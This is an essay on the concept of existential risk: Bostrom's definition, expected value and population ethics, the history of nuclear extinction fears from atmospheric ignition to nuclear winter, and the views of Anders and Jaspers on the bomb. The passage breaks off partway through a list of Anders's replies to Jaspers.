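# Existential risk as a concept: from the atomic bomb to Bostrom's definition and its critics

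## The concept and the ideas it depends on

An existential risk is a danger to humanity's entire future as well as to the people alive when it strikes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the term and defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate the intelligent life that arose on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". "Potential" means, roughly, the valuable future still open to humanity. Researchers use the concept mainly to discuss the worst that new technologies could do, and their usual examples are nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced artificial intelligence. Bostrom's list also includes asteroid impacts and a world government that halts progress.

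An event needs to satisfy only one of the definition's two halves. A war that kills everyone satisfies the annihilation half. The half about lost potential also covers disasters that humanity survives. Suppose a single government takes control of the whole world, with surveillance good enough to stop every rebellion before it starts. The takeover might kill few people, and the population might even grow afterwards. But if the regime lasts as long as people do, most of the people who will ever live will live badly, and humanity will lose whatever better future it might have built. Both Bostrom and the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, count a permanent global tyranny among the cases the concept has to cover.

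The tyranny belongs in the same category as the war because it never ends. Whether an event counts as an existential risk depends on what remains possible for humanity afterwards, and neither its cruelty nor its death toll settles that. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. Two regimes could therefore treat people identically, year by year, and be classified differently because only one of them collapses.

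### Risk, catastrophe, extinction and collapse

An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, but writers often blur the two terms. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives an example from a paper on pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assume that each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this is the probability that such a pandemic creates any chance of catastrophe at all. But any global pandemic carries at least some tiny probability of extinction, so the figure makes sense only as the probability of the catastrophe itself.

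For Bostrom, a risk depends on the probability that people assign given the best knowledge they have, so a risk can also be real when the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. He counts the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, as the first existential risk humans created, because some people worried at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but in 1945 the probability, given what was known, was not quite zero.

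Greaves describes a difficulty with one definition of existential catastrophe, as an event that in fact destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this definition, someone writing shortly after a global totalitarian takeover could not be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, since the regime might still fall. Even so, the same person could have known beforehand that the takeover was a grave existential risk and worked to prevent it.

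Premature human extinction is the clearest form of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe, but Greaves points out that extinction that late would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to a decision.

A collapse of civilisation destroys governments, industry and much technical knowledge but leaves survivors. Whether it is an existential catastrophe depends on whether their descendants can rebuild an industrial society. Bostrom suggests that they might fail because earlier generations may have used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easy to reach, but also that surviving records of past technology could make industrialising easier the second time. However terrible, a collapse from which humanity recovered after five hundred years would not be an existential catastrophe. It would be one if people never rebuilt and lived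 at subsistence level until they died out, because the collapse would have destroyed their potential without killing them all. A collapse could also lead slowly to extinction, because humans in stone-age conditions might be no more resilient than other animals, a question Bostrom leaves open.

An observer a year after the war would have trouble telling which of these had begun. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which classifies disasters that AI might cause, cautions that a low estimated chance of recovery does not establish that a collapse is irreversible. The philosopher Toby Ord is more permissive and, in a passage of his book *The Precipice* (2020) that Convergence Analysis quotes, applies the term even to a collapse that leaves a remote chance of recovery. The difference between these positions is small, but it means that calling a collapse existential may mean either that humanity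 will not recover or only that recovery is very unlikely.

Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković use a broader term, global catastrophic risk, for anything that might seriously damage human well-being across the world. According to *Extinction of the human species*, they proposed a threshold of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation sets it at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. The Black Death far exceeded the lower threshold, killing up to 200 million people according to Thomas Moynihan's *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020). Yet Bostrom places it, with the two world wars, among the disasters that did not determine the long-term fate of the species. He calls such disasters endurable, which he says does not necessarily mean acceptable.

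On the loose definition, every existential catastrophe is also a global one. This need not be true if a global catastrophe is defined by a minimum number of deaths. A tyranny that took over the world with little bloodshed would fall below both death thresholds and might still be existential, so existential catastrophes are not simply the ones that kill the most people.

### Expected value

Someone who wants to compare a small chance of extinction with a certain but smaller harm needs to put probability and magnitude on one scale. The usual tool is expected value. It is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

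$$EV(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,V(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if someone performs act $A$, and $V(o)$ is the value of that outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. Leaving it at home leads to either a dry walk with free hands (worth 10) or a soaking (worth 0), so its expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Taking the umbrella guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5, so the walker should take it.

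The advice can change even if the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order. If the free, dry walk is worth 8, the encumbered one 4 and the soaking 2, leaving the umbrella scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.4. Taking it scores 4, so the walker should now leave it. The decision therefore depends on how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and people disagree about this in the case of extinction.

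A made-up case shows why expected value matters so much for this subject. One programme will certainly save 1,000 lives. Another will lower, by one in a million, the probability of an event that would kill all eight billion people now alive. The second programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks higher, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves notes that reductions this small could plausibly score very highly. The figure of 8,000 also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and counting them raises the total with every future generation one assumes.

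Expected value theory is the prevailing account of rational choice, but it is contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods with no common measure, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Unbounded value and imprecise probabilities look especially hard to avoid when the whole future is at stake and nobody has ever observed the event in question.

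### Counting people who do not yet exist

Whether to count unborn people in the sum is a question for population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes that differ in who exists or how many people exist.

On the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, summed over everyone who ever lives. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that this total is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare, and that zero is usually set at the point where a life becomes worth living. Adding a happy person therefore makes the world better. On this view, the loss from premature extinction includes the welfare of every good life that would have followed, which could far exceed the loss to the people who die in it.

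Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. The philosopher Jan Narveson put the underlying idea in its best-known form in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If everyone now alive chose to have no children and lived a full and contented life, a simple view of this kind would imply that the end of the species was no worse than its survival, while the total view would count it as an enormous loss.

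The total view and person-affecting views both have problems. The total view implies that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of flourishing ones. Person-affecting views have proved very hard to state in an acceptable form. One version counts only people who exist now, so it implies that a future generation in bliss would be no better than a future generation in torment.

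The dispute is mostly about the part of Bostrom's definition that covers annihilation. Greaves thinks it is unclear how bad extinction would be on a person-affecting view. She also mentions others who might not regret extinction, such as those who give strong priority to preventing suffering or who believe that humans do other species more harm than good. She expects that even these people would want some concept of existential catastrophe, and would probably apply it to a permanent totalitarian takeover.

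### Human extinction as an idea before 1945

Stories about the end of the world are ancient, but Moynihan argues that the idea of human extinction is only a few centuries old and differs in kind from apocalypse. A religious apocalypse comes as a judgement, and meaning outlasts it in an afterlife, in the gods or in a reborn creation. The word "apocalypse", as Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* notes, derives from words for unveiling. Extinction reveals nothing, and the physical universe goes on with nobody left to find meaning in it. Moynihan ranks the discovery that humanity could go extinct among its crowning achievements. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Elites Against Extinction* objects that his book, which tells this flattering story, never mentions eugenics.

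Nineteenth-century writers made human extinction a subject of fiction. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville wrote the first "last man" fiction in 1805, and in Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826) a pandemic kills humanity while the rest of nature carries on. In 1844 Vladimir Odoevsky imagined humanity blowing itself up after overpopulation and exhausted resources had ruined civilisation.

H. G. Wells coined the phrase "atomic bombs" in his novel *The World Set Free* (1914). As Émile Torres (2023) describes them in *Human Extinction*, pilots throw these bombs onto cities from their cockpits, and an invented element called Carolinum then keeps exploding and never quite burns out. The bombs destroy whole cities and send radioactive vapour drifting for miles. Humanity survives, and the war leads to a harmonious world state.

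### What was missing in 1945

In August 1945, two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Each bomb could destroy a city, but the first test had ended the fear that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and it was hard to see how else a handful of them could kill everyone. It is disputed when people first linked nuclear weapons with extinction; in Moynihan's timeline, the danger becomes pressing only from about 1950.

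Philosophers had barely begun to ask what it would mean for humans to have the power to end humanity, and no one had developed an argument that extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. According to Hear This Idea, Henry Sidgwick had declared in 1874 that letting the species die out would be the greatest conceivable crime for a utilitarian. But Moynihan credits Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which was not published until 1984, with clearly stating why total extinction is uniquely bad.

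## How human self-destruction came to seem physically possible, 1945–1983

A weapon could end the human species only if it also killed people far from any target, in places like Siberia, the Amazon or the middle of the Pacific. From 1942 onwards, scientists proposed several ways a weapon might do this. Most of them looked less dangerous after someone had checked the figures.

### Igniting the atmosphere

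The earliest proposed mechanism for human self-destruction required only one atomic bomb. In the summer of 1942, a handful of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design, and Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the surrounding air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the bomb heated the nearby air enough to start this fusion, the energy released might heat the next layer of air, and the reaction might spread around the planet.

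Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took the idea that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere seriously enough to travel to warn his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe stayed behind and did the calculation. In an interview nearly fifty years later, transcribed in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and Edward Teller had very quickly agreed. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) notes that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not strictly call ignition impossible. At the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had ignited.

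Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report in 1946. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates at each temperature $T$:

$$S(T) = \frac{\text{rate at which the hot air loses energy}}{\text{rate at which fusion supplies it}}$$

They called this ratio the safety factor. If it stays above one at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

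Energy escapes from the hot air in stages. Fusing nuclei throw out fast fragments, which collide with other nuclei and heat them. Some of the energy passes more slowly to the electrons in the gas, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. The surrounding air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy leaves. Where the three men lacked data, they assumed the worst. They took nitrogen nuclei to fuse about as often as their size would allow, and each fusion to release the most energy plausible. Even under these assumptions, the losses "always overcompensate the gains", according to the report's abstract, reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

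The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 at more than a hundred billion degrees. But a bomb of the time heated the surrounding air to only roughly a million degrees. By the report's figures, heating a large enough sphere of air to the dangerous temperature would have required completely fissioning more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the bomb tested in 1945 held about six kilograms of plutonium.

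The three men concluded, less confidently than they had begun, that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they asked for more work because the argument was complicated and the experimental basis poor. They also noted that a reaction which stopped after a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere on a catastrophic scale. The experiments came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. The physicists who ran it were not told directly why the measurements were needed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, they found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 calculation had assumed, which widened the margin of safety. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, calculated that setting off a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the oceans would take seawater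 with twenty times its actual content of heavy hydrogen and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, answering readers who wondered why the Sun could sustain nuclear reactions if air and water could not. He explained that the Sun's bulk traps its radiation, whereas a small pocket of heated air or water loses its heat almost at once. Even at the centre of the Sun, where he put the temperature at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions take millions or billions of years to use up their fuel. He told a Senate committee, as *Time* reported, that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

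In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for a magazine. Her article is the source of the long-repeated claim that the builders of the bomb accepted a "three in a million" chance of destroying the world. The figure is probably worthless, and later writers disagree about what she reported. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton decided in advance that the project would go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. According to Horgan, he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The two figures differ by a factor of nine. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, three in a million means some 7,000 expected deaths, and one in three million means fewer than 800.

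Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance whatever of ignition. He was not a neutral witness, since the calculation was partly his own. Still, the 1946 report supports him in one respect. It compared energy gains with energy losses under pessimistic assumptions, which gives a safety margin but not a probability. It is hard to see which wartime calculation could have produced a probability in the millionths. Compton may have been putting a number on his own unease. Bethe thought that Compton had never seen the calculations.

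### Szilard's cobalt bomb

With ignition out of the way, a weapon that killed by blast had no obvious route to everyone. President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, which draws its energy from fusion and has no natural upper limit on its size. Four scientists discussed the decision on NBC radio that February. The transcript, published by Bethe, Brown and colleagues (1950), in *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb*, includes Bethe's explanation of how destruction grows with explosive power. If $Y$ is the power of the bomb, $r$ the radius of destruction and $A$ the area destroyed, then roughly

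$$r \propto Y^{1/3}, \qquad A \propto Y^{2/3}$$

A bomb a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb destroys things ten times as far away, and so ruins a hundred times the area. One such bomb could flatten greater New York, about 300 square miles. But the Earth has some 57 million square miles of land, so flattening all of it by blast would take nearly 200,000 of these bombs.

Radioactivity is not subject to this limit because the wind spreads it. Bethe pointed out that hydrogen bombs release many neutrons, which turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that persists for thousands of years. Enough bombs might make life impossible. The physicist Leo Szilard replied that this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs, and that there was a much quicker way to do it deliberately.

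Most elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons. A designer could surround a hydrogen bomb with a suitable element, which the explosion would make radioactive and carry into the upper air. Szilard imagined an element that would stay radioactive for about five years, long enough to drift round the world and settle everywhere as dust. He calculated that fifty tons of neutrons would be "plenty to kill everybody", and that producing them would take about five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen.

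When ordinary cobalt absorbs a neutron, it becomes cobalt-60, which emits penetrating gamma rays and loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. A bomb that would use this reaction became known as a cobalt bomb. Fifty tons of neutrons would make roughly 3,000 tons of cobalt-60. Spread evenly over the planet, that is only five or six grams per square kilometre, but anyone living on the contaminated ground would keep absorbing radiation month after month. People can wait out the worst of ordinary fallout in a shelter because most of its radioactivity fades within weeks, but they would have to stay underground for many years to outlast cobalt-60.

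James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, checked Szilard's proposal in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later that year. He found nothing that made it impossible in principle, but the device would have been enormous, and he doubted that the dust would settle evenly. Uneven dust matters for extinction because Szilard had calculated an average dose, while the survival of the species depends on the people who receive the smallest one. Rain and wind could leave some valleys or islands nearly clean while other places received many times the lethal amount.

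Szilard worried that a country losing a long war could threaten to detonate its bombs unless the enemy halted, though he did not expect any government to want everyone dead. He did not think the enemy could risk ignoring the threat. Harrison Brown, who chaired the discussion, said that killing everyone might be easier than killing only the people of one country, because nobody knew how to keep the dust over a chosen territory, and Szilard agreed. The broadcast annoyed David Lilienthal, who had just stepped down as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) printed the text in April alongside his attack and Szilard's reply.

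### Castle Bravo and the fear of fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* (Torres 2023) gives the expected yield as about six megatons (the energy of six million tons of TNT) and the actual yield as about fifteen. Newspaper figures from that April, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*, were four to six megatons expected and about fourteen measured. The designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it fed the fusion reaction.

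The fireball lifted millions of tons of crushed coral coated with radioactive material. Much of it fell within hours as white flakes over about 7,000 square miles of ocean. By evening, the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat downwind, had nausea and headaches from radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, later died. Finer particles travelled much further, and instruments detected traces in India, Australia, the United States and parts of Europe.

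No one had tried to make this bomb especially dirty, so Szilard's special design no longer seemed necessary. If a single test could do this, a war fought with hundreds of hydrogen bombs might unintentionally cover every inhabited region in fallout. This was an inference; instruments had found traces worldwide, but the deadly fallout was regional. According to a 1955 American civil defence booklet quoted by Torres, the wind could carry it nearly 200 miles. Concluding that a war would deliver a lethal dose to every continent required assumptions about the number of bombs, the height of the explosions and the weather that nobody could yet test.

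The philosopher Bertrand Russell did more than anyone to bring the inference to the public. On 23 December 1954, in a BBC broadcast called "Man's Peril", he told six or seven million listeners that it was now possible to build a bomb 25,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. If exploded near the ground or under water, it would send up particles that would fall back as deadly dust or rain. Russell admitted that nobody knew how far the particles might spread, but he said the best authorities were unanimous that a war with hydrogen bombs was "quite likely to put an end to the human race". He warned that if many were used there would be "universal death", quick for a few and slow for most.

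The broadcast drew many letters, and Russell turned the text into a joint statement by scientists. In one of his last letters, Albert Einstein agreed to sign it. The letter reached Russell in Paris just after the news of Einstein's death. Nine other scientists also signed, including Percy Bridgman, who had worried in 1946 that an underwater atomic test might ignite the sea.

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of July 1955 repeats much of Russell's radio address "Man's Peril" word for word, including the fear of universal death, but it weakens one claim. Russell had told his listeners that a war with hydrogen bombs was quite likely to end the human race, whereas the manifesto says only that it "might possibly" do so. The manifesto also concedes that none of the experts its signatories relied on would call the worst outcome certain. Its claim that extinction is possible, and that nobody can be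 sure it would not follow, is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests but more defensible.

### Whether the fear began in 1945 or 1954

Torres argues that the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, not Hiroshima, first led people to think that humanity might destroy itself, because traces of the test's fallout turned up all over the world. On this account, almost nobody connected the bombs of 1945 with extinction. People saw them as far bigger versions of the weapons states already used on each other. References to human extinction were very rare before the test and common soon afterwards.

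So far the texts support Torres, including one by Russell that seems to be a counterexample. In an essay he began between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Russell wrote that unless humanity acquired a little common sense, "we shall all perish". But he expected an atomic war to wipe out the great cities, break communications and leave small farming communities living on local produce, as in the Dark Ages. Since he expected survivors, the phrase must be an exaggeration or a loose name for the death of civilisation. An army lieutenant who told an Ohio newspaper in 1946 that soldiers would fight the war after next with spears also assumed that some people would survive. In 1958, when the philosopher Günther Anders proposed counting years from Hiroshima, he already knew about hydrogen bombs.

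Torres goes further, though, and says that in those years no one worried that splitting the atom could extinguish humanity. That is wrong. Bethe wrote his March 1946 article on ignition in response to what he called "much public discussion" of a chain reaction in the air, and he mentioned a published story in which such a reaction destroyed the whole Earth. Torres may have had only war in mind, but these people feared that splitting the atom could cause human extinction by accident.

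Fallout had also worried scientists for years. At Los Alamos, Reines (1947) set out in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* to estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the whole planet's air. In October 1949 the scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, and most of them cited alarm about the global effects of its radioactivity. These documents, which did not reach the public at the time, show only that scientists were discussing worldwide contamination, which is not the same as extinction.

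The strongest evidence against 1954 as the date comes from February 1950. In a statement that the *New York Times* printed and that Bethe and colleagues reproduce in a footnote, Einstein said that a successful hydrogen bomb would make "annihilation of any life on earth" technically possible through radioactive poisoning of the atmosphere. He did not mention cobalt or a special design. Two weeks later, Szilard described his method for killing everybody on national radio. It is very hard to read either man as describing a return to village farming. Both statements also fit Moynihan's view that the danger became pressing around 1950.

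It seems that prominent scientists publicly described human extinction by nuclear weapons four years before Bravo, and that Bravo made the idea common. In 1950 no hydrogen bomb existed, and Szilard called his own scenario a "fantastic possibility". By the end of 1954, fishermen had fallen sick and radioactive dust had reached several continents. Torres may well be right about how often people wrote of extinction, since a few early statements cannot refute a claim about frequency. But they do refute the claim that 1954 was the first time anyone regarded human self-annihilation as a real possibility.

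### Kahn's doomsday machine

A threat like Szilard's appeared ten years later in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Kahn imagined a device, costing perhaps ten billion dollars, whose only function was to destroy all human life. He thought it would probably work through long-lived radioactivity or a major change in the climate. Its owner would bury it deep underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If the sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American soil, the computer would set off the device.

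Unlike Szilard's, this version leaves no human being to make the final decision, and Kahn thought this was its appeal as a deterrent. An enemy might doubt that a president would kill everyone on Earth, himself included, over five ruined cities, but it could not doubt a machine in the same way. Kahn wrote that a deterrent should frighten the enemy, be certain to operate, persuade people that it will operate, and be cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. He gave the doomsday machine high marks on most of these qualities.

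Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. A single sensor failure, a misreading of events, or an enemy who attacked despite the threat would kill everyone. He proposed it to expose a weakness in the theory of deterrence. If the best deterrent is the most terrible and most automatic threat, then a government should build this machine, and anyone who objects needs to explain why a somewhat smaller automatic massacre would be acceptable. Kahn showed that a government might have a strategic reason to want the capacity for extinction, but he assumed that engineers could make the machine work, so his proposal adds little evidence that anything could physically kill everyone.

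### Nuclear winter

Fears of extinction faded somewhat in the 1960s and returned in the early 1980s, when researchers identified soot from burning cities as another way nuclear war could kill. Nuclear explosions would ignite buildings, fuel and plastics, and the fires would send up black soot. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise into the dry upper atmosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. It would then spread around the hemisphere, and perhaps beyond, blocking the sunlight that warms the ground and grows food. People thousands of miles from any target could die this way without receiving any dangerous radiation.

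Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the calculation in *Science* in December 1983, and their title named the effect nuclear winter. In their main case, a war of 5,000 megatons put about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air. Average daylight fell to a few per cent of normal, and inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C. The effect depended more on what burned than on the size of the war, and even 100 megatons aimed at city centres could bring months of freezing temperatures in summer.

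In the same issue, twenty biologists led by Paul Ehrlich wrote that cold, darkness and radiation could wreck farming across the northern hemisphere, and that the damage might be global if the smoke crossed the equator. They thought the human population might conceivably fall to prehistoric levels or lower, and that extinction of the species "cannot be excluded". Like the signatories of 1955, they claimed only that extinction could not be ruled out, and they gave no probability.

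The first nuclear winter model, published in 1983, simplified the atmosphere to a single vertical column, with no winds to move the smoke and no oceans to release stored heat. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included both, and found much milder cooling. They gave the 1983 model's apocalyptic conclusions a vanishingly small probability, but still expected large numbers of people far from the fighting to starve.

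Later work partly reversed the correction. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues reported that 150 million tonnes of soot would cool the planet by seven or eight degrees on average. The cooling would still be about four degrees after ten years, because the soot rose higher and stayed up longer than in earlier models. In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and others fed such results into models of crops and fisheries. They estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly by famine, though Australia and New Zealand could still feed their inhabitants.

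All these figures depend on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and researchers disagree about that. In 2018, a Los Alamos group led by Jon Reisner modelled a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and his colleagues objected that the group had simulated a place with too little to burn. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies traced the effects of nuclear weapons through fires, smoke, climate and food, and found substantial uncertainties and missing data.

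None of this makes extinction look likely. Torres concludes that the most recent studies point to survivors even after an all-out war, but holds that Russell and Einstein were right to worry given the science of their time. The models support the first point only in part, because they estimate harvests and deaths over just a few years. A study that projects two billion survivors does not show whether those people would keep industry and government going, or rebuild them if they failed. Bostrom allowed for this uncertainty in 2002, when he kept nuclear war on his list of existential risks partly because its climatic effects were poorly understood and partly because future arms races might produce larger arsenals than the Cold War did.

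## Philosophers on the bomb and the end of humanity, 1945–1979

Two days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the French writer Albert Camus wrote in the newspaper *Combat* that humanity now had to choose between collective suicide and an intelligent use of science. He did not explain how a bomb could kill everyone. Over the next three decades, several philosophers also left the physics aside and asked what the end of humanity would destroy besides the people alive at the time, and whether anything could justify risking it.

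In October 1945, Jean-Paul Sartre wrote that "humanity had to be one day in possession of its death" (translated by Antoine Bousquet in *Nuclear existentialism*, 2024). Sartre argued that humans had until then gone on living without having decided to, but that a species able to kill itself has to consent to living every day and every minute. He thought this was a purer kind of freedom than any before it. He expected the "little bomb" that had killed a hundred thousand people to give way to bombs that killed millions and threatened the Earth. His article is further evidence that the fear of extinction began before 1954. But the weapons of 1945 could not do what Sartre and Camus feared, and Bousquet thinks both men were writing about the bomb in the abstract, as a sign that humanity had crossed a threshold. Neither later wrote at length about the philosophy of the bomb.

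### Anders: humanity can be killed

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, wrote about the bomb for much of his later life. His main essay on it appeared in 1956 in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Human Beings"). *Reflections on the H Bomb*, published in English the same year, is a shortened version of that essay, according to UC Santa Barbara's page about him. Anders divides history into three chapters by what people could truthfully say about death. For most of history, they could say that all men are mortal. In the Nazi extermination camps, where the machinery left almost nobody to die naturally, they could say that all men are exterminable. Since the bomb, they can say that mankind as a whole is exterminable.

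Anders thought human extinction would differ enormously from even mass murder on the scale of the camps, which leaves other people alive to remember the dead. He compared famous people to passengers with a high reputation aboard a ship that nobody on land has heard of. Their fame is worth something while the ship sails. If humanity perished, he wrote, the past would "die a second time", because nothing would distinguish what had existed from what had never existed.

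The last step of Anders's argument is hard to accept, because if a woman was happy in 1800, it will still be true after humanity is extinct that she was happy. Extinction would end the memory of her and anything she left for others to continue, and Anders may have needed only that for his argument.

He also counted future people among the victims. In February 1959 a student committee against nuclear armament brought him to Berlin, where he left the students a discussion paper, *Theses for the Atomic Age*. Anna Pollmann describes the visit in *The Second Death*. In the paper he calls future generations our neighbours in time and says that if we set fire to our own house, the flames will spread to houses the unborn have not yet built. His example is nuclear testing, which harms both present and later generations.

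But testing and extinction affect later generations differently. A child born with an injury from fallout is a victim of the test, whereas after extinction no children are born. Someone with a person-affecting view will therefore ask whom their absence harms. Anders treats the two cases alike and has no answer to this question.

### Why people fail to fear the bomb

Anders's best-known idea tries to explain why people live so calmly with the bomb. He thought people in earlier ages could imagine more than they could make, whereas people now make things whose effects they cannot imagine. He called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. He argued that emotions have a limited capacity. A person can repent one murder, has fewer scruples about shooting a hundred people, and may have none about bombing a city, because they cannot imagine a city full of corpses.

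It follows that the size of a crime can make it easier to commit. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too small to produce a reaction. Anders proposed that some stimuli are "supraliminal", or too large to produce one. He added that modern organisations divide destructive work into so many small tasks that nobody has to think about the result. One person maintains a machine, another checks a calculation, and each can have a clear conscience about work that ends in millions of deaths.

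Anders based these claims on reflection and the example of the Holocaust, and did not test them. His claim about organisations seems more secure because it does not depend on a theory of how much a person can feel. But his claim about emotion would explain how a species could be unmoved by the prospect of its own end, which Camus and Sartre had left unexplained.

Anders's remedy was to practise being afraid. His *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, published in a German newspaper in 1957, tells readers to begin each day with the thought "Atom" and to have the courage to be frightened. He wanted a fear that would send people into the streets instead of under their beds. But he was unsure whether this could work. In the 1956 essay he left open whether people can enlarge their emotions at will, and observed that those who try to feel the danger usually fail and go back, shamefaced or relieved,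 to ordinary life.

### The age that cannot end

Anders argued that even if every government destroyed its nuclear weapons, humanity would still "have" them, because people would know how to build them. Burning the blueprints would not help either; he compared them to Plato's ideas, which nothing can destroy. So he thought disarmament could not be the final goal. The goal had to be never to use the bomb, "although there will be no day on which we couldn't use it".

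He concluded in the *Theses* that this is the last age of history, even if it lasts for ever, since only the end of humanity could remove the possibility of self-destruction. This is plausible, but he did not discuss a collapse severe enough to destroy technical knowledge. That would also remove the possibility for a time, though survivors might later rediscover how to make the weapons.

A possibility that never disappears need not lead to disaster. If the chance of a war that ends humanity were 1 per cent every year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century, and about one chance in 23,000 of avoiding one for a thousand years. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent but people halved it every decade, it would never reach zero, yet humanity would have about an 82 per cent chance of never destroying itself in this way. These figures are invented, but they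 show that Anders's argument about knowledge leaves open how dangerous the last age will be. He ended the *Theses* by warning of a high probability of disaster, but gave no figure.

### Jaspers: two ways to lose humanity

Karl Jaspers, a psychiatrist who had become one of Germany's most prominent philosophers, published a book on the bomb in 1958, translated into English as *The Future of Mankind*. He thought fear of retaliation could delay a nuclear war but not prevent one indefinitely. He argued that only abolishing war could do that, and he did not believe treaties would abolish war unless individuals first changed their moral outlook.

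Jaspers rejected surrender to the Soviet Union, which seemed to offer the West a way out in the meantime. According to Bousquet, Jaspers held that people are fully human only when they are free, and that freedom includes the ability to give up one's life for something that matters more. Total rule destroys this freedom, and Jaspers wrote that human life under it would be "an artificial horror", unlike even the life of animals in nature. People who submitted to survive would therefore have lost what made survival worth wanting. He considered total rule as grave a danger as the bomb, and concluded that people may stake life, "individual life as well as all life", for the sake of a life worth living.

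Jaspers's comparison anticipates the part of Bostrom's definition about lost potential. Total rule might leave almost everyone alive, yet Jaspers put it on the same scale as the other disaster. This is very close to the later idea of an existential catastrophe without extinction. But for Jaspers the loss was that people under total rule would no longer be living as humans should. He did not describe it as the loss of a better future they might have had, and his argument does not require the regime to last for ever.

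Anders thought the comparison was wrong, and in the *Theses* he named Jaspers among the people who defend the bomb as protection against totalitarianism. He had four replies:

- The United States had already used the bomb, at a time when it was in no danger of falling under totalitarian rule.
- The argument dated from the years when only one side had the bomb, and had since become suicidal.
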